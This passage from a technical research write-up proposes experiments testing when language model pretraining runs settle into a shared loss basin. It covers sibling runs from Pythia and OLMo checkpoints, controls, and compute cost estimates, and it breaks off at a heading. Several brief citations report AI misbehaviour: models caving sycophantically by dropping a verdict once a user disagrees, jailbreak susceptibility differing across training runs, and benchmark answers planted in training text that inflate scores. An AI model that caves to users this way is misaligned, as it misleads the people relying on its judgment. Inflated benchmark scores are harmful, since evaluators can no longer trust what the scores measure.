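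Li and Shen ran one test on material other than Wikipedia text, using three sets of multiple-choice questions. The aligned blend of the Pythia-1B models scored far below the originals. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell from 71% to 56%, where guessing between the two options would give about 50%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it fell from 84% to 64%, while a blend without alignment scored 36%. Alignment recovered some of the accuracy lost in blending, but a low barrier on Wikipedia text did not mean that the blend kept the original models' abilities.

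The best evidence on the other side comes from Theus and colleagues' small language model. Matching weights without using any text lowered its barrier from 4.35 to 1.57 nats, so much of the connection existed before any search on the loss. That search then improved on the match while leaving the orderings of neurons and heads essentially unchanged and mostly turning the rotation by less than 45 degrees. This argument is much weaker at a billion weights. Weight matching alone left Pythia-1B's barrier at 4.75 nats, slightly higher than with no alignment, so the reduction appeared only once the search used the loss.

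Li and Shen aligned their models only in pairs, so a further check would use three models. Sharma and colleagues distinguish weak connectivity, where each pair of models can have its own alignment, from strong connectivity, where one alignment per model connects all of them at once. Only strong connectivity would justify saying that the runs share a basin. When Sharma and colleagues aligned two image classifiers to a third, the barrier between the first two was much higher than when the two were aligned directly to each other, although it shrank as the networks became wider. Theus and colleagues cite an argument that alignments trained on the loss are especially likely to fail this check, because they may overfit the landscape between one pair.

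### How low a barrier has to be

Frankle and colleagues' cut-off of 2 percentage points of error can't be applied to a barrier measured in nats. According to Sharma and colleagues, researchers usually set the threshold at the expected noise in the measurement. This works for a test set of 10,000 images, but text for evaluating a language model is almost unlimited. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 3 nats, averaging over a million independent tokens would leave an uncertainty of 0.003 nats, and a hundred million would leave 0.0003. With enough text, any barrier above zero would exceed the threshold.

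The variation between whole runs gives a more useful scale. In the 300-million-weight models described earlier, final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats when both initialization and data order varied. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 0.008 × √2 = 0.011 nats, so a gap of 0.02 nats between two runs of the same recipe is unremarkable. It is therefore reasonable to call a barrier "close to zero" if it is below 0.02 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity increase of about 2%. This threshold is based on five runs of a fairly small model, so results should always include the measured barrier as well as the verdict.

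By this standard, none of Li and Shen's pairs is connected. The 0.18-nat barrier for Pythia-160M, which they describe as near zero, raises perplexity by 20%. It is also several times as large as the 0.04 nats by which Open-1B's held-out loss fell between 150 and 250 billion tokens of training. Still, they reduced the original barrier by about 95% for the two larger Pythia pairs in the table.

### What a low barrier has to be compared with

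Sibling runs that branch late in training have little time to separate, so the loss barrier between them will fall towards zero even if the model has not committed to a solution. Showing early commitment therefore requires, as a null, an estimate of the barrier expected without it.

The barrier between two siblings can shrink just because they end closer together. Suppose the loss along the line between them forms a smooth hump with constant downward curvature c, and they are a distance d apart. The barrier is then c·d²/8, so halving the distance cuts it to a quarter. If siblings spawned at one step end 10 units apart with a barrier of 0.8 nats, and siblings spawned later end 5 units apart with a barrier of 0.2 nats, the curvature is the same and the shorter distance explains the lower barrier. A barrier of 0.01 nats at 5 units would be a real change. Experimenters should therefore report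 the distance between siblings along with the barrier.

Kiss and colleagues used a control that would also work here. For each pair of networks, they chose a random point as far from the first network as the second one was, and interpolated towards it. If the loss rises towards the random point but stays flat towards the second network, closeness alone can't explain the low barrier. If it stays flat in both directions, the control is inconclusive. That may happen often in large models, because the accuracy of Kiss and colleagues' wide image classifiers barely changed on the way to random points at this distance, and dropped sharply only when the points were five times as far away.

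The most convincing control is the equal-length training that Frankle and colleagues used for their smaller networks. For a language model, this takes a lot of compute. It also changes the experiment, because the later siblings train on more text than the original run did.

Aligned connectivity needs a different null, because the main risk is that the search can connect almost any two models. A suitable null is a pair of models that solve the task in different ways, which the search should fail to connect. Such pairs may exist, since *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) cites evidence that language models without a linear connection can generalize differently. The search may be too flexible, because it removed over 90% of the barrier between the two HF models, which were trained on quite different text.

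### Connected models that disagree

Siblings can make different predictions even when the barrier between them is exactly zero. Suppose a test consists of two sentences. One sibling has a loss of 1 nat on the first and 3 on the second, and the other has the reverse, so both average 2. If the midpoint has a loss of 2 on each sentence, its average is also 2, so the barrier is zero even though the siblings' losses differ by 2 nats on each sentence.

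Something similar happens with real models, at least between independent runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. Benchmark accuracy varied widely even when only the initialization changed, while perplexity stayed fairly stable. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) gave several pretraining runs the same safety training and found that refusal rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.98 between copies of one run and 0.81 between separate runs on the same data.

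Those two comparisons suggest a way to scale behavioral commitment. Divergence between independent runs shows how much chance can change when the runs share nothing, and divergence between repeated measurements of one model shows how much is measurement noise. Divergence between siblings should fall between these two levels. The useful number at each spawn point is the sibling divergence above the noise level, as a fraction of the gap between the two levels. Sharing a basin may reduce this fraction, but the fraction can't be calculated from the barrier.

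The definitions also differ in what they imply about each other. Data commitment implies basin commitment if the changes of text it covers are at least as disruptive as ordinary training noise. Behavioral commitment implies nothing about raw barriers, since two models can have identical outputs and different coordinates. These are the criteria for each:

| Sense | Models to compare | Criterion | Null or reference |
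|---|---|---|---|
| Basin commitment | Siblings spawned at step k, raw weights | Barrier below 0.02 nats on held-out text for every pair | Siblings trained for equal lengths, or a barrier that falls faster than the squared distance |
| Aligned connectivity | Three or more independent runs, after function-preserving changes | Barrier below 0.02 nats for every pair, with one alignment per model, on kinds of text the search did not use | The same search on models that solve the task differently |
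| Behavioral commitment | Outputs of siblings spawned at step k, input by input | Divergence close to that between repeated measurements of one model | Divergence between independent runs |
| Data commitment | Copies from step k, one given a stated change of text | Copies end no further apart, in barrier or behavior, than unaltered siblings | Siblings spawned at the same step without the change |

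## Spawning sibling runs from public checkpoints

Some developers publish checkpoints from the whole course of a pretraining run, so an experimenter can test for basin commitment without pretraining the parent model. Each published checkpoint can serve as a spawn point, and only the siblings need training. The protocol would look roughly like this:

1. Choose spawn points spread across the parent's run.
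2. At each one, load the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the step count.
3. Make at least three copies, and give each its own random ordering of the text that the parent had not yet read.
4. Train every copy to the parent's final step, on the parent's learning rate schedule, with the same batch size, software and number of processors.
5. Measure the loss along the straight line between every pair of finished siblings, on training text and on held-out text.
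6. Compare the barriers with those from independent runs and from copies that received identical training noise.

### Restoring the run

The optimizer's running averages set the size of each step. For each weight, Adam keeps an average m of recent gradients and an average v of their squares, and it moves the weight by about η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate. Gradients often change sign from batch to batch, so m is usually much smaller than √v. If m is 0.002 and √v is 0.01, the weight moves by a fifth of the learning rate.

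Without the saved averages, Adam starts them at zero and corrects for that, so on the first step m equals the current gradient g and v equals g². The ratio m/√v is then +1 or −1, and every weight moves by the full learning rate, five times as far as in the example. Siblings with different data orders would take this large step on different batches and in different directions, which would separate them immediately and make the parent look less committed than it was. An experimenter without the optimizer state could approximate the averages by feeding batches through the model with its weights frozen until the averages fill up. The real averages would differ somewhat because they came from slightly earlier weights.

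The step count matters because the learning rate depends on it. A sibling spawned at step 28,000 should continue with the rate for step 28,001. If the software restarts the schedule, the sibling repeats the warm-up and the peak, and travels further than it should. Frankle and colleagues restarted the schedule on purpose in their equal-length control, but that belongs in a separate experiment.

### Changing only the data order

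The simplest way to change the data order is to reshuffle the text that the parent had not read by the spawn point. All the siblings then have read the same sequences by the end of training.

Siblings that switch to the ready-made orders from PolyPythias would differ in what they read as well as in when they read it. Van der Wal and colleagues released the shuffled, tokenized text for each seed, but each order covers the whole collection. If a sibling switches to one after 20% of a single pass through the data, about 20% of what it reads from then on will be documents it has already seen, and it will never read about 16% of the collection.

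Reshuffling the remaining data requires knowing which data the parent run had already trained on. For Pythia, this information is public in principle. EleutherAI, which trained the models, notes in *pythia 70m* that every Pythia model trained on the same data in the same order, and *Pythia* describes tools for rebuilding the software that fed the data to the models.

Rebuilding the data order correctly is difficult. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* reports resuming the deduplicated Pythia-70M from its published initial weights, with the original software versions but on different hardware. The cosine similarity between the new weights and the published checkpoints, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction, was 0.9999 at step 128, 0.990 at step 512 and 0.933 at step 1,000. Training on the standard Pile instead of the deduplicated version gave a similarity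 of 0.922 at step 1,000, so the wrong text left the copy only slightly further from the published model than the right text did.

Changing the shuffle made even less difference. At step 128, the distance to the published weights was 3.89 with one of the software's shuffling steps on and 3.93 with it off, although the researcher checked that the two settings produced different text. I would expect the true order to give a noticeably smaller distance, so either neither setting was right or other differences from the original setup had already swamped the effect of data order.

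A stricter check could use the Pythia checkpoints from steps 1 and 2, which are one batch apart. The experimenter would train the step-1 model on the supposed next batch and compare the change in its weights with the change between the published checkpoints. Comparing the weights themselves would not work because they have hardly changed by step 2. In the researcher's runs, the distance at that step rounded to 0.00 with either version of the Pile. The saved weights would also need enough digits to record such a small update.

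An error in the reconstructed order would have a limited effect on the sibling comparison, since all the siblings would share the same slightly wrong remainder of the data. It would be more serious for any attempt to replay the published run.

Some pretraining runs change their data mixture partway through, so reshuffling must stay within each phase. OLMo-2 models read a specialized mixture in the last phase of pretraining, and OLMo-3 7B has a middle phase that includes instruction-like text. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured the effect of that middle phase by planting a verdict in a conversation and comparing how often the model dropped it after a user disagreed and after a neutral remark. The difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of the new mixture. If one sibling read that text earlier, the experiment would test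 how the data, rather than training noise, affects which solution the model commits to.

### Which checkpoints are public

Pythia is the best-documented option. It has ten model sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights. Each run took 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, or just under 300 billion tokens, and saved 154 checkpoints on the schedule described earlier for PolyPythias.

EleutherAI used to share optimizer states only on request, but it has now made them public for at least some models. *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* contains the optimizer state at all 154 checkpoints, along with the training configuration, and *neox ckpt pythia 31m seed7* does the same for one of the PolyPythias runs.

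| Suite | Models | Checkpoints | Optimizer state | Data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B weights, on the standard or deduplicated Pile | 154 per run, steps 0 to 143,000 | Public for Pythia-1B at every checkpoint; confirm for other sizes | Public, with tools to rebuild it |
| PolyPythias | Nine extra seeds each at 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M | 154 per run, same steps | Public for 31M seed 7 at every checkpoint; confirm for other runs | Public for every seed, already shuffled |
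| OLMo-2 1B, early training | One run | 37, every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000 | Confirm before use | Confirm before use |
| OLMo-3 7B, first stage | One run | From step 0 to about 1.41 million | Confirm before use | Confirm before use |

The OLMo models are larger and more recent than most of the Pythia suite, but an experimenter would need to confirm that everything needed to resume their training is available. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, studied both OLMo runs in the table using only their weights, which are not enough to continue training from a checkpoint.

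The 37 early OLMo-2 checkpoints may also stop too soon. They cover about 76 billion tokens. Reblitz-Richardson gives about 2.2 trillion tokens for the full run, which would put the last early checkpoint at 3.5% of training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 trillion for the OLMo-2 runs it studied, which would put that checkpoint at 1.9%. ResNet-20 became stable at 3%, so on the longer estimate the early checkpoints would end before even that point. Testing the ResNet-50 point would require later checkpoints on either estimate.

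Many more checkpoints than these are public. Huang and Cai collected 504 pretraining checkpoints from families including OLMo-3, Apertus, SmolLM3 and K2-Horizon. Older collections are less suitable. Van der Wal and colleagues list ten GPT-2 runs, at two sizes, with 600 checkpoints each; ten Llama-2-style runs with 7 billion weights, whose 21 checkpoints are not public; and MultiBERT, whose models predict hidden words within a text instead of the next token.

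### Checking the files

Published checkpoints can be mislabeled. The researcher who tried to reproduce Pythia-2.8B found two online collections in which every checkpoint, whatever its step number, was a copy of one final model. Siblings spawned from such a "step 1,000" checkpoint would start from a finished model and would probably all stay in its basin, so the run would falsely seem to have committed almost immediately. Measuring each checkpoint's loss before using it would catch the problem, because the loss should fall steeply over the early checkpoints.

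The same researcher concluded that the Pythia-2.8B model labeled deduplicated was most likely trained on the standard Pile, which makes it a poor choice of parent. In *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, a user listed checkpoints absent from several Pythia collections. EleutherAI later uploaded the missing 12B checkpoints.

In the first release of Pythia, three model sizes trained for 71,500 steps with batches twice as large as the others, and EleutherAI renamed their checkpoints to match the other models' step numbers. For those three sizes, the file labelled step 1,000 comes from step 500, so anyone who sets the learning rate from the label will get the wrong value.

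The standard Pythia models are also better parent models for sibling runs than the deduplicated ones. They were trained on just under one pass of the Pile, while the deduplicated models were trained on about one and a half passes of their smaller dataset. Testing whether a run can commit when it sees nearly all its text only once therefore requires the standard models.

### Spawn points on Pythia

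The results on image classifiers suggest which checkpoints to spawn sibling runs from, though we don't know whether to match language models to them by share of the run or by number of steps.

| Where the classifier became stable | Equivalent step in Pythia | Nearest checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 1.5% of the run | 2,145 | 2,000 and 3,000 |
| ResNet-20, 3% of the run | 4,290 | 4,000 and 5,000 |
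| Inception-v3, 16% of the run | 22,880 | 22,000 and 23,000 |
| ResNet-50, 20% of the run | 28,600 | 28,000 and 29,000 |
| ResNet-20, by number of steps | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in this range, so the experiment could place the commitment point to within 0.7% of the run, or 2.1 billion tokens. That is precise enough near step 28,600 but coarse near step 4,290, where the number of completed steps grows by a quarter from one checkpoint to the next.

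An experimenter could fill the gap by resuming the parent at step 4,000 and saving a checkpoint every 50 steps up to step 5,000. The resumed parent would drift slightly from the published one, but this does no harm because siblings only need to share a parent. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* used the same spacing, in a run of only 10,000 steps, to study a skill whose development the released checkpoints were too far apart to show.

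A reasonable plan is to start with a coarse sweep, perhaps at steps 0, 512, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000, 28,000 and 72,000, and then add spawn points wherever the barrier changes fastest. Bisection alone would use fewer runs, but it assumes that the barrier falls steadily as the spawn point moves later, and one unrepresentative pair of runs could send the search in the wrong direction.

The sweep should also span the known changes in how these models learn. Van der Wal and colleagues found an initial learning phase between about steps 1,000 and 10,000, followed by a critical phase that lasted until about step 100,000. In both Pythia and OLMo-2, Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that the model's internal representations collapsed onto a few directions during the learning rate warm-up, then spread across more dimensions, and later consolidated again. Nobody knows whether commitment is related to these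 phases. If it is, closely spaced spawn points around the end of the warm-up would be the most likely to show it.

Comparisons between Pythia sizes need care because the peak learning rate falls as the models grow. EleutherAI's training settings list 0.001 for the 70-million-weight model and 0.00012 for the 6.9-billion-weight model. A lower learning rate probably makes training more stable, so larger models might commit earlier for that reason alone. An experimenter could separate the effects of size and learning rate by retraining a small model at the large model's rate.

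### Measuring the barrier

Two of the five image classifiers looked less stable on their training images than on test images, so I would measure the barrier on three samples from the Pile: text the siblings trained on before the spawn point, text they trained on after it, and text held out from training. If a model sees its training text only once, the barriers should be similar on all three. A higher barrier on the text from after the spawn point would suggest that the siblings had memorized different parts of it.

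Measuring points besides the midpoint of the line is also worthwhile. Before alignment, the Pythia pairs that Li and Shen studied all peaked at the midpoint, but their OLMo-7B pair peaked about four tenths of the way along. Once the siblings are trained, measuring extra points takes almost no additional compute.

Distance in weight space can't replace the barrier, even as a first check that takes little compute. Kwok and colleagues found that distance predicted the barrier well for their image classifiers but hardly at all for fine-tuned language models.

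### Controls

The upper reference is the barrier between independent runs, which share no training. Measuring it requires no new training because PolyPythias has ten finished runs at each model size, which make 45 pairs per size.

Li and Shen's barriers for Pythia, which ranged from 3.74 to 9.89 nats, seem to offer the same thing for larger models. But the two models in each pair, one trained on the standard Pile and the other on the deduplicated version, may not be independent. The researcher who worked on Pythia-2.8B compared the first-release versions of such a pair and found a cosine similarity of 0.993 after 1,000 steps. Two random initializations of that size would have a similarity much closer to zero, and 1,000 steps of training would not make them that similar, so these models almost certainly started from the same weights.

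If the same is true of the sizes Li and Shen used, their Pythia pairs are siblings spawned at step 0 and trained on two versions of the same text. This would also fit their finding that matching weights had no effect for Pythia-1B, since Kwok and colleagues found that matching also failed in image classifiers that shared an initialization. Comparing the published step-0 checkpoints would take a few minutes and show whether each pair started from the same weights.

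The lower reference, a same-noise replica, comes from training two copies of a checkpoint on the same batches in the same order. If the arithmetic is fully deterministic, the copies should finish identical, so any barrier between them points to a bug. Otherwise, the barrier shows the effect of hardware rounding alone.

Rounding depends on how the software divides the work. The Pythia-2.8B researcher used gradient accumulation, in which each processor handles a batch in several pieces and adds up the results. Cutting the number of pieces from 32 to 8 reduced the distance to the published model from 3.75 to 2.36, while a different type of graphics processor made no visible difference. All the siblings, including the replicas, should therefore use the same number of processors and pieces.

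The published final model is a sibling at every spawn point because it continued from each of those checkpoints. Pairing it with each new sibling would add comparisons without any extra training. However, the barriers in those pairs would also reflect any differences between EleutherAI's setup and the experimenter's, so the published model should not be the only comparison.

Three siblings per spawn point give three pairs and four give six, although pairs that share a model are not independent evidence. The test should also use more than one parent, because a barrier could depend on the particular run. PolyPythias has up to ten parents at each model size. Seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights had sudden loss spikes and ended with unusual accuracy, so I would include them but report them separately.

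The single-perturbation variant applies Kwok and colleagues' design to language models. Two copies of a run differ by one controlled change, such as a different batch for a single step. Kwok and colleagues argue that a single change causes no more instability than ordinary noise does, so if one swapped batch separates the copies, siblings under ordinary noise should separate too. The variant needs deterministic arithmetic, because otherwise rounding differences will disturb the copies at every step and hide the effect of the deliberate change.

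### What the results would mean

The null hypothesis for this test is that the barrier shrinks only because siblings spawned later have less time to separate. To estimate roughly how it would shrink for Pythia, suppose that siblings drift apart like two random walks whose steps are proportional to the learning rate. The squared distance between them then grows with the sum of the squared learning rates after the spawn point. If the curvature between them stays constant, the barrier grows in proportion to the squared distance. Assume also that, ignoring the warm-up, the learning rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, as it did for Open-1B.

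Under these assumptions, the barrier between siblings spawned 3% of the way through the run would be 93% as high as between siblings spawned at the start. It would be 53% as high for siblings spawned at 20% and 11% as high for those spawned at the halfway point. If the barrier at the start were 5 nats, it would fall below the proposed threshold of 0.02 nats only for siblings spawned after about 87% of the run. The curve is only a guide, because real training isn't a random walk and the assumption of constant curvature is inaccurate for a barrier of several nats.

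If the barrier were 5 nats for pairs spawned at step 0 and below 0.02 nats for every pair spawned at step 28,000, the later barriers would be more than a hundred times lower than the guide predicts. If this held for several parents and on all three samples of text, it would be strong evidence that Pythia commits within the first fifth of pretraining. Barriers that followed the guide would mean that the run had no special point of commitment, and that siblings spawned later had lower barriers only because they had less training left in which to separate.

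A barrier that fell early but levelled off at 0.1 nats would be harder to interpret. I would call it partial commitment, because the siblings would be much closer to one another than independent runs are, but blending their weights would still give a model with a perplexity about 10% higher than theirs.

The controls could change the interpretation of the results. If same-noise replicas ended up as far apart as ordinary siblings, the experiment would still be valid, but the run would be so unstable that rounding alone could decide its basin. If swapping a single batch had no effect while ordinary siblings still separated, the run could withstand an isolated disturbance but not the accumulated noise of the remaining steps.

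If the barrier between the raw weights stayed high, the experimenter could align the siblings with Li and Shen's method to test whether they differ only in their internal coordinates. The earlier doubts about how much of the match the search itself creates would apply here too.

Running the sweep on both Pythia and OLMo-2 1B would help settle whether commitment depends on the number of steps or on the share of the run completed. The two use batches of about the same size, but OLMo-2's run is at least seven times as long. If commitment depends on the number of steps, both should commit at around step 4,000. If it depends on the share of the run, Pythia should still commit at around step 4,000, about 3% of its run, but OLMo-2 should commit at step 31,000 or later.

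### Has anyone run this test?

There appears to be no published sweep of sibling runs in language model pretraining. Kwok and colleagues used the closest method, but their language model experiments begin after pretraining has finished or paused. They took MultiBERT checkpoints from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000, along with intermediate OLMo checkpoints. They then changed the weights slightly during fine-tuning on other tasks. The final checkpoint had the largest barriers on two of the five MultiBERT tasks, but this does not show whether pretraining itself would have ended in the same basin.

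Li and Shen's Pythia pairs may provide one point on the curve. If the two models in each pair shared initial weights, the high raw barriers mean that none of the seven sizes they tested had committed at step 0, at least when the siblings read different versions of the Pile. The four larger image classifiers were not stable at initialization either.

In the comparison of first-release Pythia-2.8B models, cosine similarity fell from 0.993 at step 1,000 to 0.476 at step 16,000 and 0.367 at step 64,000, then ended at 0.427. Most of the separation therefore happened between steps 1,000 and 16,000, roughly the first tenth of the run. But weights can move far apart without leaving a basin, as they did in the ResNet-20 siblings, and nobody has measured barriers between siblings spawned between those steps.

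## What sibling runs cost and what small models can show

Each sibling has to train from its spawn point to the end of pretraining, so a sibling spawned a fraction f of the way through takes 1 − f of the compute of a full run. A sibling spawned at 90% takes only a tenth of a run, but measuring those barriers at the early spawn points, which are the informative ones, would take almost a full run per sibling.

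### Counting in full runs

Suppose an experimenter trains m new siblings at each of several spawn points f₁, f₂ and so on. The cost in full runs is

m × [(1 − f₁) + (1 − f₂) + …].

For spawn points at 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the run, the sum in brackets is 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.50 = 5.12. Two new siblings at each point therefore take as much compute as 10.24 full runs, or 5.12 if the original run serves as one of the two. Three new siblings per point, the minimum in the protocol above, would take 15.36.

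Comparing siblings with each other gives extra pairs without more training. A sibling spawned at 1% and another spawned at 20% form a pair that split at 1%, because both have the original run's weights at that point and their data differ from then on. The six siblings in the 5.12-run budget, plus the original, form 21 pairs: six that split at 1%, five at 2%, and so on down to one at 50%. All six of the earliest pairs include the same sibling, though, so if that run were unusual, it would distort all six comparisons.

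### Bisection and shortened siblings

An experimenter who suspects that commitment happens in the first 20% of the run can locate it by bisection. The first test is at 10%. If the siblings from that test share a basin, the next test is at 5%; otherwise it is at 15%. Each test halves the interval, so five tests narrow it from 20 percentage points to about 0.6. With two new siblings per test, the five tests take as much compute as 8.4 to 9.6 full runs, depending on where the transition lies. Testing every percentage point from 1 to 20 would take as much as 35.8 full runs.

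Bisection uses nearly as much compute as the six-point sweep and locates the transition much more precisely, but it is slow because each test has to finish before the experimenter can choose the next. If a full run takes 60 days, five tests take eight to ten months, whereas all the siblings in a sweep can train at once. Testing two points per round cuts the interval to a third, so three rounds, with six spawn points in total, narrow it to 0.7 percentage points.

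The search assumes that the barrier falls steadily as the spawn point moves later and that siblings spawned at 20% share a basin. Checking the second assumption adds 1.6 runs. If each of the five verdicts had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all five would be right only 59% of the time.

Stopping every sibling after a fixed number of steps saves far more compute. On Pythia, 10,000 steps are 7% of the run, so the twelve siblings in the six-point sweep would take 0.84 of a full run's compute instead of 10.24. Every pair would also have the same time to separate, whatever its spawn point. However, siblings with a low barrier after 10,000 steps might still separate later in the run. Siblings stopped midway would also still have a high learning rate, so the barrier between them could be higher or lower than after the rate had decayed.

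Ending shortened sibling runs with a brief learning rate decay would reduce the second problem. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) did this for a shortened OLMo-2-1B run in *Train Once, Answer All*. They followed the original learning rate schedule for 90,000 steps, then lowered the rate to zero over another 10,000. The model's benchmark scores were reasonably close to the original's, although it had trained on far less text.

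Short runs are most useful for ruling out spawn points. If siblings spawned at 1, 2 and 5% already have a high barrier after 10,000 steps and the others do not, the experimenter could drop those three pairs and train the other three to the end. The total would be 4.8 full runs, less than half the compute of the full sweep. This assumes that siblings never rejoin after they separate, which nobody has tested in language models.

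### What a full run costs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimate the cost of a run by dividing its number of arithmetic operations by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rental price. They assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, of which pretraining uses 15 to 35%, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour.

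Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. Training Pythia-12B on about 300 billion tokens therefore took about 2.2 × 10²² operations. At the middle of both ranges (25% utilization and $2.25 per chip-hour), that is 24,000 chip-hours and $55,000. The sweep column below covers two new siblings at each of the six spawn points.

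| Pythia model | Chip-hours for one run | Cost of one run | Cost of the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 140 | $320 | $3,300 |
| 410M | 830 | $1,900 | $19,000 |
| 1B | 2,000 | $4,500 | $47,000 |
| 6.9B | 14,000 | $31,000 | $320,000 |
| 12B | 24,000 | $55,000 | $560,000 |

The true costs could be half or twice these estimates within Denain and Wu's ranges. The smallest models probably run at less than 25% chip efficiency, so the costs in their rows are likely too low. Even so, a university group could afford the sweep at a billion weights.

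Commercial models cost much more to train. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million. The estimate is uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague. It also covers all of the model's training, so pretraining alone would have cost less. Based on the $490 million figure, the sweep would cost $5.0 billion, or $2.5 billion if the original run is used as one of the siblings.

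According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and in 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D). If the split is the same this year, a $5.0 billion sweep would take a fifth of OpenAI's R&D compute. It would occupy every chip OpenAI had at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, for 60 days. OpenAI's current runs are probably larger than Grok 4's, so a sweep at their scale would take a larger share.

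*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that training, research and internal use cost Anthropic at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. The same sweep would cost up to 85% of that.

Denain and Wu's figures allow a comparison with what companies spend on experiments. They estimate how much of each company's R&D compute went to final runs, which produced its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never released. Suppose that each company's largest model took half of its final-run spending, and that the company ran a sweep on that model:

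| Company | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Sweep as a share of the rest | Sweep with the original as one sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 54% | 27% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 72% | 36% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 150% | 75% |

The assumption of one half is only illustrative, and it is especially doubtful for MiniMax, where a video generator took about 40% of the final-run spending. Still, for any of these companies, a sweep on its main model would use a large part of the experimental budget. A single pair would cost less. Spawning one new sibling 20% of the way through a Grok 4-sized run, with the original as its partner, would cost about $390 million. A full sweep on a model that costs a hundredth as much to train would cost about $50 million, or 0.2% of OpenAI's likely R&D compute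 spending this year. A developer who wanted to study commitment would almost certainly choose the smaller model.

### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk cut the cost of pretraining experiments by combining ten in a single training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens, modifying 1.8% of them. In most of the experiments, they replaced a little of the ordinary text with material for the experiment, spread evenly through training. In one, they added texts about invented entities and then asked the model questions about them. In another, they planted the answers to benchmark questions. Scores rose about one percentage point when the answers appeared four times in the training text and 19 points when they appeared 144 times. The original OLMo-2-1B served as the control.

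The method depends on the experiments not changing one another's results. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked this in advance by continuing training from existing checkpoints, and found the interactions negligible in their setup. The main run also reproduced results from five earlier studies, and the experiments had little effect on its overall performance.

A single run can't test commitment in this way. Each of the ten experiments has its own outcome, such as the score on one benchmark, so one model can supply all ten. The outcome of a sibling test is the final set of weights, and each run produces only one. Learning whether different training noise would have led to another basin takes at least one more run. Combining several noise treatments in one run would not help, because noise affects every weight at every step, so the run would respond only to their sum.

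One of the ten experiments, which comes close to the subject, tracked individual batches. It found that the model predicted a batch's text much better just after training on it, then lost a large part of the gain. A single batch could still affect where a run ends up, because a language model could forget the batch's text after the batch had changed the course of training. Tiny early changes did redirect Kwok and colleagues' image classifiers.

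If the retrained model started from the same weights as the original OLMo-2-1B, the two are siblings spawned at step 0 and trained on slightly different text. Their learning rates matched for the first 90,000 steps, so if both models' checkpoints from step 90,000 exist, an experimenter could measure the barrier between them with very little compute. Bordt and Pawelczyk also released software for continuing the training of OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 models, which could make it easier to spawn siblings from those families.

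### Learning phases across model sizes

Since full sweeps are practical only on small models, their value depends on whether large models behave the same way. The best evidence that they do comes from studies of learning phases.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read linguistic information such as parts of speech from the internal representations of the PolyPythias models. They measured the angle between probes from successive checkpoints to gauge how fast the representations were changing. At every size from 14 to 410 million weights, the angle grew until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000, and then shrank to around 20 degrees. They conclude that trends in the smaller models reliably predict those in the larger ones. They also cite a finding that Pythia models of every size develop similar internal circuits between about steps 1,000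 and 5,000. If a run commits when it forms these circuits, small and large models might commit at the same step, but no experiment has linked commitment to circuit formation.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) extended the comparison to 12 billion weights, using more than 1,400 checkpoints. They measured how closely each model's predictions followed n-gram probabilities, which use counts from the training text to estimate how likely a word is given the n − 1 words before it. Early in training, the predictions were closest to plain word frequencies, then moved towards two-word patterns, and later towards longer ones. The order was the same at every size, on both training collections, and in Mamba and RWKV models, which process text with a running summary instead of a transformer's attention.

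These phases are weak evidence about basins, because independent runs such as the PolyPythias seeds also go through them and normally don't share a basin. Michaelov and colleagues also trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same sequences. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities from any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93. But a transformer and a Mamba model have different kinds of weights, so you can't draw a line between them and measure a barrier along it. The phases probably reflect which patterns in the text are easiest to learn, and runs that end in different basins would learn those patterns in the same order.

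The two studies also found differences between model sizes. Larger models moved further from short n-gram patterns as training went on. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, benchmark accuracy fell at every PolyPythias size except 410 million weights, most of all in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues link the drop to a known weakness of small models, whose representations have too few dimensions for their large vocabularies. A run whose accuracy falls partway through training may not settle the way a larger model's does.

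Training settings are a more direct reason for doubt. In the image classifiers, width, optimizer and probably batch size affected how early a run became stable, and developers change these settings as they scale up. Grok 4 also took about 10,000 times as many chip-hours as Pythia-12B would at the rates above, whereas the largest Pythia model has about 860 times as many weights as the smallest. Extrapolating from Pythia to a frontier model therefore covers a wider range of scale than the Pythia models do.

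### A size sweep

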